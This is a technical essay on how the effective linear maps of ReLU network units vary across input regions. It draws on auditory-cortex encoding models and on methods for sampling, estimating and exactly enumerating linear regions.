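The rise from 1 to 5 takes one step, but the unit responds to it for three steps. At each step, only the gate at the position of the rise is open, so the template moves with the rise. Any fixed map that did the same job would lose detail. For example, the average of the three maps is (1/3, 0, 0, −1/3), which compares the newest level with the oldest and no longer shows that the unit compares neighbouring levels. Keshishian and colleagues observed a similar loss of time resolution in the linear receptive field of a site with strong temporal hold.

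To measure the effect, they correlated each map with the map n steps later, before and after shifting the later map back by n steps, for every n from 1 to 30. In the small example, maps one step apart have a correlation of −0.5 before the shift and 1 after it. A site's temporal hold is the largest n for which shifting significantly improves the correlation over the whole test. The improvement must be consistent but can be small. Successive windows share 39 of their 40 time steps, so the roughly 4,000 comparisons are far from independent.

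**Shape change** is the variation that remains after removing the shifts. Keshishian and colleagues moved each map to the delay at which it best matched the site's average map, recalculated the average, and repeated this until the shifts settled. They then measured shape change as the complexity of the aligned maps. Differences in strength alone don't increase this measure either, because the maps are still multiples of the same pattern.

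| Average per site | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 41.0 | 59.7 | Yes |
| Gain change | 0.0046 | 0.0049 | No |
| Temporal hold, in 10-millisecond steps | 10.1 | 15.7 | Yes |
| Shape change | 38.8 | 46.8 | Yes |

Alignment reduces the difference in complexity between the two regions from 18.7 to 8.0. More than half of the extra diversity in the superior temporal gyrus therefore comes from templates that shift in time, rather than from templates with different patterns. Comparing the raw maps, as in the face experiment, would have counted every shifted copy as a different template.

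Together, the three measures predicted a site's complexity with a correlation of 0.94 between predicted and actual values. A high correlation is partly expected, because shape change is itself the complexity of the same maps after alignment. Predicting how much the network improved on the linear model is a fairer test, and the correlation there was 0.76. Gain change contributed to this prediction in both regions, temporal hold contributed in the superior temporal gyrus, and shape change contributed slightly in Heschl's gyrus. In the superior temporal gyrus, sites with more temporal hold also tended to have more shape change, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

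The significance tests treat each site as a separate observation, although all 97 came from five people. The regional difference might therefore be less certain than the small p-values suggest.

### Why most sites had only one cluster

Keshishian and colleagues next asked whether a site's maps fell into distinct groups. They ran k-means on the aligned maps, using correlation distance, and chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic. They found one main cluster at 84.9% of the sites. The number of clusters per site ranged from 1 to 6, with a mean of 1.43 and a standard deviation of 1.26.

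These figures imply that the sites with more than one cluster had nearly four on average. The standard deviation is so large that most of these sites must have had either two or six clusters. A few sites therefore account for nearly all the clustering, and the mean of 1.43 describes hardly any site well.

A unit whose maps form a single cluster can still have several different maps. Alignment had already removed shifts in time, and correlation distance ignores differences in strength, so only differences in shape could produce separate clusters. The unit in the four-level example has eight different maps, one for each combination of its three gates, but the three maps in its table become identical after alignment and would fall into a single cluster.

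Maps can differ in shape without forming several clusters, because the gap statistic favours a single cluster when the maps spread out continuously, however wide the spread. The shape change figures suggest that this was common. A site whose aligned maps all had the same shape would score 1, and the averages were 38.8 and 46.8. Small singular values inflate these averages, but values this high are still hard to reconcile with one fixed shape at most sites.

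The alignment may also have favoured a single cluster, because shifting each map to best match the average makes the maps look more alike, even if the site has no temporal hold. Some correction was necessary, though, because without alignment k-means would probably have split a template that moves smoothly through the window into arbitrary groups by delay.

The gap statistic removes the need to fix the number of clusters at four, as the face experiment did, but it describes a continuous range of shapes by a single average.

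For two sites with more than one cluster, they showed each cluster's average map beside the average spectrogram of the sounds that produced it. The average maps had clearly different patterns, as did the spectrograms. Averaging all of a site's maps mixed these patterns together. The spectrograms show what kind of sound the network uses each template for, which can't be seen from the maps alone.

### Would another network give the same maps?

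A map that is exact for one network can still reflect quirks of that network's training. To check for this, Keshishian and colleagues divided the training data into 20 segments and trained 20 networks for each site, leaving out a different segment each time. They then averaged the 20 maps for each moment, keeping a weight only if it had the same sign in at least 19 of the 20 networks and setting the others to zero.

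Averaging maps from different networks at the same input is safer than averaging maps from different inputs, which can produce a template that the unit never applies. The average of the 20 networks' predictions is itself a piecewise-linear function of the input, and the average map is its exact map. Setting weights to zero makes the map inexact. It can also make the map vary slightly more over time, because a weight near the threshold may be kept at one moment and zeroed at the next.

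The check shows that a weight's sign doesn't depend on any one segment of the training data. Any two of the networks shared 18 of the 20 segments, though, so the check can't show what weights the networks would have learned from different data. Keshishian and colleagues estimate that doubling the training data would reduce the networks' prediction error by about 11%, so longer recordings might have changed the maps.

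They also trained networks from ten random starting points, divided them into two groups of five, and compared the groups' average maps. The maps and the three measures of variation were highly consistent between the groups, and the measures also agreed between two halves of the test speech. However, averaging over five networks hides some of the disagreement between individual ones.

All these checks used one network design. Rançon, Masquelier and Cottereau (2025) compared 11 kinds of model on recordings from ferrets, rats and zebra finches in *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*. For each neuron, they computed the gradient of each model's response, starting from a blank spectrogram, and correlated the gradients from different models. Most of the models based on fixed receptive fields had gradients similar to one another's. The recurrent networks, which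 carry information forward from one time step to the next, also had gradients similar to one another's, but these differed from those of the first group. The gradients of the convolutional network and the transformer (the type of network behind most language models) differed from those of both groups.

The weights therefore depend partly on the choice of model, even when every model is fitted to the same neuron. This doesn't necessarily undermine the maps computed during speech, because a blank spectrogram is unlike most of the training sounds, and the recordings may do little to determine a model's gradient there. A more relevant test would compare the models' gradients on natural sounds.

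A second difficulty is that Keshishian and colleagues state that their method can't be used on recurrent networks, while a network with a 400-millisecond window can't show any effect of earlier sounds. This seemed to matter little in their recordings, since recurrent networks predicted only 1% better in Heschl's gyrus and 3% better in the superior temporal gyrus. Rançon and colleagues found a larger advantage across eight datasets. Their best recurrent model had an average noise-corrected correlation of 51.2% with the recordings, compared with 46.7% for the convolutional network. Their analysis also suggests that auditory neurons have a memory of several seconds, so some changes in the map may be caused by sounds that came before the window Keshishian and colleagues used.

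The method of Rançon and colleagues works on any differentiable model. After the first gradient, it repeatedly changes the sound to increase the response, much as Erhan and colleagues searched for preferred images. It shows a neuron's preferred sound, but not the range of maps that the model applies to ordinary sounds.

### The same variation in single neurons

An electrode on or in the brain picks up the combined activity of many neurons, which alone could make the maps vary. If each neuron had one fixed template and a threshold, their summed activity would behave like the second-layer unit in the worked example, whose map changes whenever one of its inputs switches on or off.

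*Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* addresses this possibility. The study used thin probes with hundreds of recording channels to record 685 neurons at nine places in the superior temporal gyrus. Eight patients listened to 110 different sentences during awake brain surgery. A single network with five convolutional layers predicted the activity of all the neurons, and it explained more variance than a linear model for most neurons. As in the earlier study, the hidden units were rectifiers and only the final layer had a bias.

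The neurons share one network and its gates, so their maps can change only at the same boundaries. The weights in the final layer determine how much each neuron's map changes there. In the 2020 study, by contrast, each site had its own gates.

The maps of individual neurons showed gain change, temporal hold and shape change, so the variation doesn't come only from combining neurons in one signal. Scores for the three properties varied widely across the 189 neurons analyzed, and most neurons scored high on only one or two. The researchers then clustered the neurons by their scores. One cluster of 110 neurons had mainly gain change and temporal hold, and the other, of 79, had mainly shape change.

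Like other clustering algorithms, this one can divide a continuous range into groups. But neurons in the first cluster tended to lie deeper in the cortex, and depth wasn't used to form the clusters, which suggests that the division reflects a real difference. The scores are relative to those of the other neurons, so a low score for shape change doesn't mean that a neuron's map kept the same shape.

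Temporal hold and shape change tended to occur together at electrode sites in the superior temporal gyrus, whereas single neurons tended to have one or the other. Each electrode may have combined signals from both kinds of neuron, which could explain the difference, but the two studies used different patients, sentences and networks.

There is less evidence for any one neuron's maps than for an electrode site's, because the neuron recordings lasted about 8 minutes, compared with 30 minutes of stories in the earlier study. The researchers were therefore strict about which weights they kept, training ten networks on different portions of the data and setting a weight to zero at any moment when its sign differed among the ten.

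### Many maps made from a few patterns

The ferret study by Wingert and colleagues helps explain how a site can have a complexity of 41 or 60 but only one cluster. In the primary auditory cortex, an average of seven of the patterns described earlier accounted for over 90% of the variation in a neuron's maps, and three accounted for 81%. The many small singular values contribute little to these percentages but add up in the complexity measure, so high complexity is compatible with a small number of patterns. The results suggest that a neuron's maps can vary continuously and still be mixtures of a few patterns.

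The maps in this study are not quite exact in the sense used so far, because the hidden units were rectifiers but the output passed through a smooth S-shaped function. Within a region, the gradient is the slope of this function times the effective map of the output's pre-activation. Its direction stays constant, but its strength changes with the response. Some of the gain change in such a model therefore comes from the output function rather than from the gates.

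A neuron's patterns often shared a best frequency, the frequency to which it is most sensitive, but differed in the rises and falls of sound energy that they matched. Wingert and colleagues tested how the neuron combined these patterns by fitting simpler models whose only inputs were how closely the sound matched each one. A model that added up the matches did about as well as a single linear receptive field followed by a fixed nonlinear function. A model that also included squares and products of the matches did better but still fell short of the full network. Predicting the neuron's response therefore requires knowing both the patterns and how they combine.

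Some of the combinations resemble the folds described earlier. If a neuron responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, its response to that pattern is V- or U-shaped, like |x|, and its map changes sign between the two sides. Wingert and colleagues found that the response to a neuron's first pattern usually rose or fell in one direction, like that of a first-layer unit, while responses to later patterns were more often symmetric. In these symmetric cases, a strong match to either the pattern or its negative usually reduced firing, but it increased firing in a minority of neurons. Two patterns with symmetric responses, offset by a quarter of a cycle, can make a neuron respond to a regular fluctuation in sound at any point in the fluctuation's cycle.

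Wingert and colleagues (accepted by *Nature Neuroscience* by January 2026) recorded many neurons at each of 67 sites, so they could compare neighbours. They scored the overlap between two neurons' patterns from 0 to 1. The median was 0.50 for neurons at the same site and 0.39 for neurons at different sites. Sharing a network's early layers could make neurons look similar, so they used networks that each covered two or three sites for this comparison.

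Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, extended the modelling to more than 3,000 ferret neurons and 42 hours of natural sound. They report that a few dimensions capture the model's activity and carry over from one animal to another. These dimensions describe the model's activations, which could have few dimensions even if the maps that produce them have many.

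In the earlier recordings, neighbouring neurons responded differently even though their patterns overlapped. The median correlation between the responses of two neurons at the same site was only 0.092. Wingert and colleagues plotted the neurons' responses along a shared set of patterns and found that each neuron responded strongly in a small area, with different neurons covering different areas. At an example site with 35 neurons, no more than seven of these areas overlapped at any point. Two units can therefore have maps made up of much the same patterns and still respond to different sounds.

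## What a sample of inputs misses, and what exhaustive enumeration can find

Neither Montúfar and colleagues, in the face experiment, nor Keshishian and colleagues, in their models of auditory cortex, estimated how many other maps the same units could apply. Nobody can list every map for networks as large as theirs, but a sample contains evidence of how much it missed. Several algorithms can find every map in a small network.

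### How many maps a unit could have

Each gate is either on or off, so a unit with G earlier gates has at most 2ᴳ effective maps. A third-layer unit in the face network has 2,000 earlier gates, so its limit is 2²⁰⁰⁰, a 603-digit number. The limit for a second-layer unit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 302 digits.

Geometry rules out some of these patterns. Each first-layer unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a space of d dimensions into at most

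C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

parts, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes from n. Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 parts, although three gates have eight patterns.

When a network has few inputs, this limit is far below 2ⁿ. Wei and colleagues counted the regions of trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, with every input restricted to between −1 and 1. A unit in a second layer would have at most one map per region. The 64 gates have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns.

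| Inputs | Most regions that 64 hyperplanes can make | Regions found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 742 |
| 3 | 43,745 | 15,800 |
| 4 | 679,121 | 188,312 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 2,149,855 |

The formula barely limits the number of patterns when a network has many inputs. If d is at least n, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so if the images have 2,304 pixels, the face network's 1,000 first-layer units could produce every pattern. The second layer is slightly more restricted. Where k first-layer units are on, every second-layer unit's map is a weighted sum of the same k weight vectors, so the second layer can divide that region into at most C(1000, 0) + … + C(1000, k) parts. Adding these limits over all first-layer patterns gives a limit for both layers together of just over half of 2²⁰⁰⁰ patterns.

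The weights of a typical network impose a much stronger restriction. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, discuss a network of 3n + 4 units that computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. Small random changes to its weights and biases destroy most of the teeth. They prove that, for randomly chosen weights and biases, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. Along a line, a unit's pre-activation rarely crosses zero many times, so each unit adds only a few boundaries.

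Their experiments suggest that training doesn't change the number of regions much. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, they counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, but always stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest, without proof, that the number of regions in the whole input space should be roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. This heuristic gives 268 million for a network with four inputs and four layers of 32 units. Wei and colleagues found 2,294,901 regions in a trained network of this size, out of 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible patterns. For the face network, which has 2,304 inputs, the heuristic gives more than 2²⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit.

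Networks with many inputs and few units can realise a much larger share of their patterns. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers of up to 15 units each on images of handwritten characters. Thirty gates have 1.07 billion patterns, and by the argument about k weight vectors, at most 614 million of them can occur. The researchers found more than 100 million regions by enumeration. They also found that the second layer cut a first-layer region into more parts when more first-layer units were on, which is the effect behind that argument.

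### The chance of missing a piece

Suppose that an input falls in a particular piece of a unit with probability p. The chance that N independent inputs all miss the piece is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

A sample of 4,000 inputs has a 1.8% chance of missing a piece that contains one input in 1,000, a 37% chance for one in 4,000, and a 96% chance for one in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of finding a piece that contains a fraction p of all inputs, the sample needs about 3/p inputs, or three million for a piece that contains one input in a million.

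A sample can therefore miss most of a unit's pieces and still find the ones that contain most inputs. For example, a unit might have ten common pieces that each contain 9% of inputs, and 10,000 rare pieces that share the remaining 10% equally. A sample of 4,000 inputs will almost certainly find all the common pieces, but only about 392 of the rare ones. Together, these make up 4% of the unit's pieces and contain 90.4% of inputs. The share of inputs is more useful for describing how the unit usually behaves, but ruling out a particular kind of response depends more on the share of pieces.

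### Estimating how much the sample missed

The probabilities of a real unit's pieces are unknown, but their total for the pieces that a sample missed is easy to estimate. Take one input out of the sample and treat it as new. Its map is new to the rest of the sample only if no other input has the same map. The share of inputs for which this is true therefore estimates the chance that the next input will show a new map:

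(number of maps seen exactly once) / N.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the fraction of the N sampled inputs that are alone in their piece to estimate the probability that the next input falls in a piece not yet seen. For a piece with probability p, the chance that N inputs miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that exactly one of N inputs falls in it is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by N gives p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which differs from the first only by a factor of 1 − p. Summing over all pieces shows that the estimate is too high by at most 1/N on average.

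For the hypothetical unit, a sample of 4,000 inputs should contain about 384 maps that occur only once. The estimated chance that the next input will fall in an unseen piece is then 384/4,000, or 9.6%, which is also the true chance.

This works only if the inputs are independent, and overlapping windows of speech or neighbouring positions of a convolutional filter are not. In such cases, it is safer to remove one whole recording or image at a time and check whether its maps occur in any of the others.

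We also need a rule for when two inputs have the same map. The direct way is to compare their effective weights and biases, with a small tolerance for rounding. Comparing the earlier gates is easier but stricter, because several gate patterns can give the same map. Neither comparison shows whether two inputs with the same map lie in one connected piece or in two separate ones, so strictly the estimate concerns new maps rather than new pieces.

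Finally, the estimate gives only the total probability of the missing maps. There could be few or very many of them, and a new map may be almost identical to one already collected.

### One training image per region

In trained networks, almost every new input can fall in a new region. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) checked how many images shared a region in standard-sized networks with performance at or near the state of the art. They never found more than one image in a region throughout training.

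If no two images share a region, every region in the sample occurs exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. A lack of repeats also sets a rough lower limit on the number of regions. If 60,000 independent images are spread over equally likely regions, the chance of no repeats reaches 5% only when there are at least about 600 million regions.

This result concerns the regions of the whole network. A hidden unit can have far fewer pieces, because many of the gates that separate two images don't affect its map. Balestriero and colleagues did find regions containing several images when they made the networks much smaller and counted only the divisions made by the first layers, which are the only ones that can affect a unit early in a network.

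Sattelberg and colleagues compared the maps themselves, which is closer to what we want to know about a unit. They found that fewer than 1% of MNIST images shared a map with another image, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a new image has an unseen map is above 99%. The figure could be much lower for a unit in an early layer, so the calculation has to use that unit's own maps.

A second set of images can directly test how well a sample covers the gate patterns. In *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, Joyce and Verschelde (2025) recorded the gate patterns of all the training images, then counted the test images whose pattern had already appeared. The table shows the average share of test images that matched, over 50 networks of each size without skip connections.

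| Network | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs, in grey | Street View house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 8 units | 99.7% | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| 3 layers of 16 units | 93.5% | 24.4% | 48.1% |
| 3 layers of 32 units | 32.0% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Coverage falls sharply between 32 and 96 gates, and the face network has 2,000 gates below its third layer. Coverage is also much lower for photographs than for digits in networks of the same size. These figures are again for whole networks. A second-layer unit in the widest network depends on only 32 gates, so its maps would repeat more often than those in the table.

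Joyce and Verschelde plotted the MNIST test images in two dimensions and observed that those in regions missing from the sample tended to lie further from the centre of their class. Images of the digits 1 and 9 were often in known regions, and images of 2 and 3 less often. A collection of maps may therefore represent typical images better than unusual ones, even when both come from the same source.

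### Uniform sampling compared with a complete list

Measuring exactly what a sample misses requires a complete list of regions to compare it with. In *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) produced such lists for single layers with random weights. They then ran uniform sampling, in which every point of the input space is equally likely, for the same computing time. The results with 128 units were as follows.

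| Inputs | All regions | Regions found by sampling | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 127 | 100% |
| 4 | 4,271 | 3,288 | 77% |
| 8 | 386,566 | 136,748 | 35% |

They conclude that uniform sampling finds large regions efficiently, but that the number of samples needed to find small ones grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This is because a region of a given relative width fills a smaller fraction of the space as dimensions are added. A region one-tenth as wide as the whole space in every direction fills 1% of a square but only one hundred-millionth of an eight-dimensional cube. By the 3/p rule, uniform sampling needs about 300 points to have a 95% chance of finding the region in the square, and about 300 million in the eight-dimensional cube.

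The exponential number of samples needed doesn't carry over directly to real data. With uniform sampling, p is the region's share of the volume, but with photographs it is the share of photographs that fall in the region. Because a tiny region could contain many faces and a vast one only visual noise, uniform samples are a poor guide to how a unit responds to faces, however many regions they reach.

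Real data have the opposite weakness, because they reach only the parts of the input space where real inputs occur. The Good–Turing estimate has the same limit, since it assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the sample. A new camera or a higher noise level breaks that assumption. So does an adversarial input, which is altered slightly and deliberately to change the network's output. An attacker can choose an input from a piece that ordinary data would never reach, even when the estimate is zero.

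Such pieces can be very close to ordinary images. Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary in their MNIST networks. The average distance multiplied by the number of units was between 0.4 and 1.5, and results were similar for training and test images. In a network with 2,000 units, the average distance would be between 0.0002 and 0.00075, far less than the distance between two typical images. A sample of images therefore leaves unexplored regions right beside each image, although crossing one boundary usually changes a unit's map only a little, if at all.

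### Finding every map along a line

A line through the input space is simple enough to examine completely, even in a large network. The ExactLine method from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds every point on a line segment where the network changes from one affine function to another.

In the first layer, each pre-activation changes at a constant rate along the segment, so its values at the two ends determine whether and where it crosses zero. If a pre-activation is a at the start and b at the end, with opposite signs, it crosses zero after a fraction a/(a − b) of the distance. Sorting these crossings divides the segment into intervals. Within each interval, the second layer's pre-activations also change at a constant rate, so the same calculation finds their crossings, and the process repeats for each later layer.

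On the segment from (0, 0.5) to (2, 1) in the worked example, this gives the two crossings described earlier. The first unit's pre-activation goes from −0.5 to 1 and crosses zero one-third of the way along, while the second's goes from −0.5 to 2 and crosses one-fifth of the way along. The second-layer unit therefore applies exactly three maps along the segment. Four evenly spaced sample points, including the ends, would fall at fractions 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of the distance. None lies inside the middle interval, between 1/5 and 1/3, so the sample could miss the map (−1, −1).

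In the worst case, the number of intervals grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with their width. In practice, most units keep the same state along the segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

One test of ExactLine used a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. Along one line of inputs, which varied the distance to an approaching aircraft, the network recommended a weak left turn almost everywhere. ExactLine found a short stretch, missed by evenly spaced samples, where the network recommended a strong left turn. Repeating the method along many lines revealed an area behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left.

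Sampling can also distort averages. Integrated gradients explains a network's output by averaging its gradient along a line from a baseline input to the input of interest, then multiplying each component of the average by the change in the corresponding input component. The gradient is constant within each interval, so ExactLine computes the average exactly. The usual sample-based approximation had relative errors of 25% to 45% against this exact value. A hidden unit's map can be averaged exactly in the same way, and this is the average in Armenta's theorem on how a response changes between two inputs.

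Listing every map along a line still covers only a small part of a unit's range. When images have thousands of pixels, even many lines leave almost all directions unexplored. But listing the maps along a line between two real images can show whether the unit passes through maps that occur at neither image, without anyone having to choose how closely to space the samples.

### Searching the whole input space

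To enumerate regions in more than one dimension, an algorithm has to decide whether a set of linear inequalities has any solution. It can do this by solving a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to those inequalities, or showing that no input satisfies them all.

Balestriero and LeCun's method considers a layer's units one at a time. The first unit's hyperplane divides the space in two. For each part, a linear program tests whether the second unit's hyperplane passes through it. The algorithm divides the part again if it does, and then moves on to the next unit either way. In the earlier example with parallel lines, the second line passes through only one of the two parts, so the algorithm finds three regions and never explores the impossible fourth pattern. The running time is proportional to the number of regions and to the number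 of inputs.

AffineLens, the method of Wei and colleagues, instead moves from each region to its neighbours:

1. Choose a bounded set of inputs, such as a box, and a starting point in it.
2. Calculate the effective map and bias of each unit in the first layer. Use linear programs to find which of their hyperplanes cross the set.
3. Find the region that contains the starting point, and calculate the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it. This centre serves as a sample input for the region.
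4. Test each face of the region for a neighbour on the other side. Add every new neighbour to a queue, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty.
5. Treat each region found as a new bounded set, and search it in the same way using the next layer's units.

Wei and colleagues prove that this search finds every region with a nonzero volume inside the chosen set. A line between any two regions within one parent region stays inside the parent, because the parent is convex. If the line passes through a point where several boundaries meet, moving one end slightly avoids that point. The line then crosses one boundary at a time, so a chain of neighbours connects the two regions. The search follows all such chains and eventually stops because the number of regions is finite.

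This guarantee can require solving a very large number of linear programs. For each parent region, the upper limit grows roughly as m(m + 1)ᵈ, where m is the number of hyperplanes that cross the region and d is the number of inputs. With 32 hyperplanes and four inputs, this is about 38 million. Most searches need far fewer, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in regions makes the method computationally demanding for networks that are wide or deep or have many inputs.

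The largest complete searches in AffineLens found about two million regions, both in a network with five inputs and one layer of 64 units and in the four-input network with four layers of 32 units. For convolutional networks trained on images, AffineLens examined only two-dimensional views based on two randomly chosen input components. The claim that it works in high-dimensional input spaces therefore rests on the algorithm rather than on a complete search of an image network.

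Drammis and colleagues searched the full space of images, with up to 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, by using very few units. Their first layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, so nearly all its gate patterns can occur. The software tests each pattern with a linear program and assigns it to one of 99 parallel workers, which finds all the regions that the second layer creates within that pattern's region. For the smallest networks, this was about 100 times faster than processing the patterns one at a time.

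Parallel computing speeds up the task, but it doesn't change how the number of regions grows. Adding two units to each of the two layers multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten. Enlarging the images had a smaller effect. If the same growth continued up to two layers of 1,000 units, there would be around 10⁵⁰⁰ regions.

Any search inside a box can miss regions outside it. Images have natural limits because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but other inputs may not. Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, derive a radius large enough to reach every linear region of a network. Tropical geometry is a branch of mathematics that uses the maximum of two numbers in place of their sum, and their sum in place of their product. In this form, a rectifier network's output is one maximum of affine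 functions minus another. The pre-activation in the worked example already has nearly this form:

2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5.

Each maximum divides the plane into two parts, and overlapping the two divisions gives the four regions found earlier. With s affine functions in the first maximum and t in the second, the algorithm may need as many as (st)² comparisons between regions. For deep networks the expressions can become very long, so Lezeau and colleagues also provide a version that works one layer at a time.

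### Why counting is hard in general

A faster algorithm is unlikely to remove these limits for all networks. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting linear regions is NP-hard and #P-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. NP-hard means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for many problems that have no known ones. #P-hard is the corresponding term for problems of counting solutions. For networks with two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions is hard.

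These results apply to a single unit because the pre-activation of a second-layer unit is the output of a network with one hidden layer. Counting a unit's pieces can therefore be hard even in the second layer, which is the first layer where a unit can have more than one piece.

Balestriero and LeCun's algorithm is fast relative to the number of regions, but that number can be exponential in the size of the network, so the algorithm's running time is consistent with these results. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, for some common definitions of a region, a program can count the regions using polynomial memory because it doesn't need to store them all at once, though it may still take exponential time.

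Hardness results describe the worst case, but the searches by Wei and colleagues show that a particular trained network may have few enough regions to count, especially if it has only a few inputs.

### Stopping at the unit's layer

To study a single unit, a search that goes through the layers in order can stop at the layer before that unit, because only earlier gates affect the unit's map. The formula for the effective map then gives the unit's weights and bias in each region found.

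In the earlier six-unit network, the complete search finds five regions. For the first unit in the second layer, the search can stop after the first layer, where there are four regions, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂. Joining neighbouring regions that have the same map and bias leaves the unit's two pieces.

The algorithm of Lezeau and colleagues includes this last step. It groups the regions that have the same affine function, then joins any that share a face. Regions that touch only at a corner remain separate. The algorithm would produce a list of a hidden unit's pieces, instead of a longer list of gate patterns, if it were applied to a network cut off at that unit.

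Listing the maps for a unit in an early layer can take much less work than listing those for the whole network. In the largest networks of Drammis and colleagues, a second-layer unit depends on only 15 gates, which have 32,768 patterns, while the complete networks have more than 100 million regions. An ordinary computer could store the map for every pattern and check what share of them a sample of images produced. A complete list is still impossible for a second-layer unit in the face network, which has 1,000 earlier gates.

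A search could still be complete within a small neighbourhood. AffineLens accepts any bounded set of inputs, including a small box around one photograph. If only ten of the earlier gates can switch inside the box, it contains at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 gate patterns, however many pixels the photograph has. The search would find every map that a unit could apply after a small change to the photograph, including changes chosen by an attacker. But the box would have to be very small. Changing each of 2,304 pixels by 0.01 moves an image a distance of 0.48. Hanin and Rolnick's measurements suggest that, for 2,000 units, the nearest boundary is hundreds of times closer than that.

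## How similar the maps of different regions are

A sample that misses nearly all of a unit's maps can still describe the unit well if the missing maps are close copies of the collected ones. Sattelberg and colleagues interpret their clustering results as a sign of such redundancy, because a limited set of average maps could replace the real ones with only a modest loss of accuracy. The strength of this argument depends on how much a map changes from one region to the next, and on how these changes add up between two ordinary inputs.

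### How much one gate can change a map

When an earlier unit k switches, the map of the unit under study changes by g·uₖ. Whether this change is large depends mainly on how many other units contribute to the map.

In the face network, a second-layer unit has 1,000 first-layer units below it. Suppose 500 of them are on and, for simplicity, that each contributes a vector of length 1 to the map, perpendicular to all the others. The map then has a length of √500, or about 22.4. Switching one unit off removes one of these vectors. The cosine of the angle between the old and new maps is √(499/500), or 0.999, so the two maps would look the same when drawn as images.

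Neighbouring regions can have almost identical maps in a network where distant regions have very different ones, because many small changes can add up. If m active units switch off and m others switch on, the cosine between the old and new maps falls to 1 − m/500, which is 0.9 after 50 such swaps and 0.5 after 250. Two images with unrelated gate patterns would have about 250 active units in common, so the cosine between their maps would be about 0.5.

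A single gate matters more when few units are active. In the worked example, which has only two first-layer units, one switch changes the map from (0, 0) to (2, −2). A gate also matters more when the units' contributions largely cancel. If two units contribute (10, 0) and (−9, 1), the map is (1, 1), and switching off the second unit changes it to (10, 0). Units with similar weights and thresholds switch at almost the same place, so a short step can cross many boundaries that change the map in similar directions.

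In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) took every hidden unit's effective map for each test image, reversed its sign if the unit was off, and measured the angles between the resulting directions. The directions agreed more closely in deeper layers. With this sign convention, leaving the region through unit k's boundary always changes a later unit's map by −g times k's direction. Where the directions agree, the jumps fall along nearly the same line and add up or cancel depending on the signs of the gains. The perpendicular vectors in the example above therefore model early layers better than deep ones.

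### More regions but less bending

If neighbouring maps are nearly the same, a network can have many regions and still be close to linear. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* by counting the regions along a line and separately measuring how much the network's outputs bend along it.

The search moves along the line one region at a time. At the current point, it holds the gates fixed and calculates each unit's pre-activation and the rate at which it changes along the line. Dividing the pre-activation by this rate gives the distance to that unit's boundary. The search steps to the nearest boundary ahead, updates the gates, and repeats until the gate pattern matches the one at the end of the line.

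On the segment from (0, 0.5) to (2, 1) in the worked example, the search stops at 1/5 and then at 1/3 of the distance, the same two crossings that ExactLine finds. Each step's length adapts to the region, so the search can't skip narrow regions as evenly spaced samples can, except those narrower than the minimum step of 10⁻⁶, which guards against rounding errors. About 2% of the regions found were no wider than that minimum.

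To measure bending, Gamba and colleagues draw a straight line between the output's values at the two ends and add up the gap between this line and the actual output:

absolute deviation = ∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx,

where f is the output, a is the straight-line interpolation, and the integral runs along the path. In the worked example, the pre-activation is 0.5 at both ends of the segment, so a is 0.5 throughout. The actual value leaves this line at 1/5 of the distance, falls to 1/6 at 1/3 of the distance, and returns to 0.5 at the end. The gap is a triangle, and with a segment length of 2.06 its area is 0.27. If the first-layer units had barely changed the slope, the segment would still have three regions but the deviation would be close to zero.

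Gamba and colleagues applied both measures to two convolutional networks, an eight-layer VGG network and an 18-layer ResNet, which has skip connections. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and also trained the VGG network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each of 1,024 training images, they made eight copies, shifted along a circle four pixels in radius, and joined them into a closed loop. Their estimates of computing time imply that a loop crossed roughly 78,000 regions in the VGG network and about four times as many in the ResNet.

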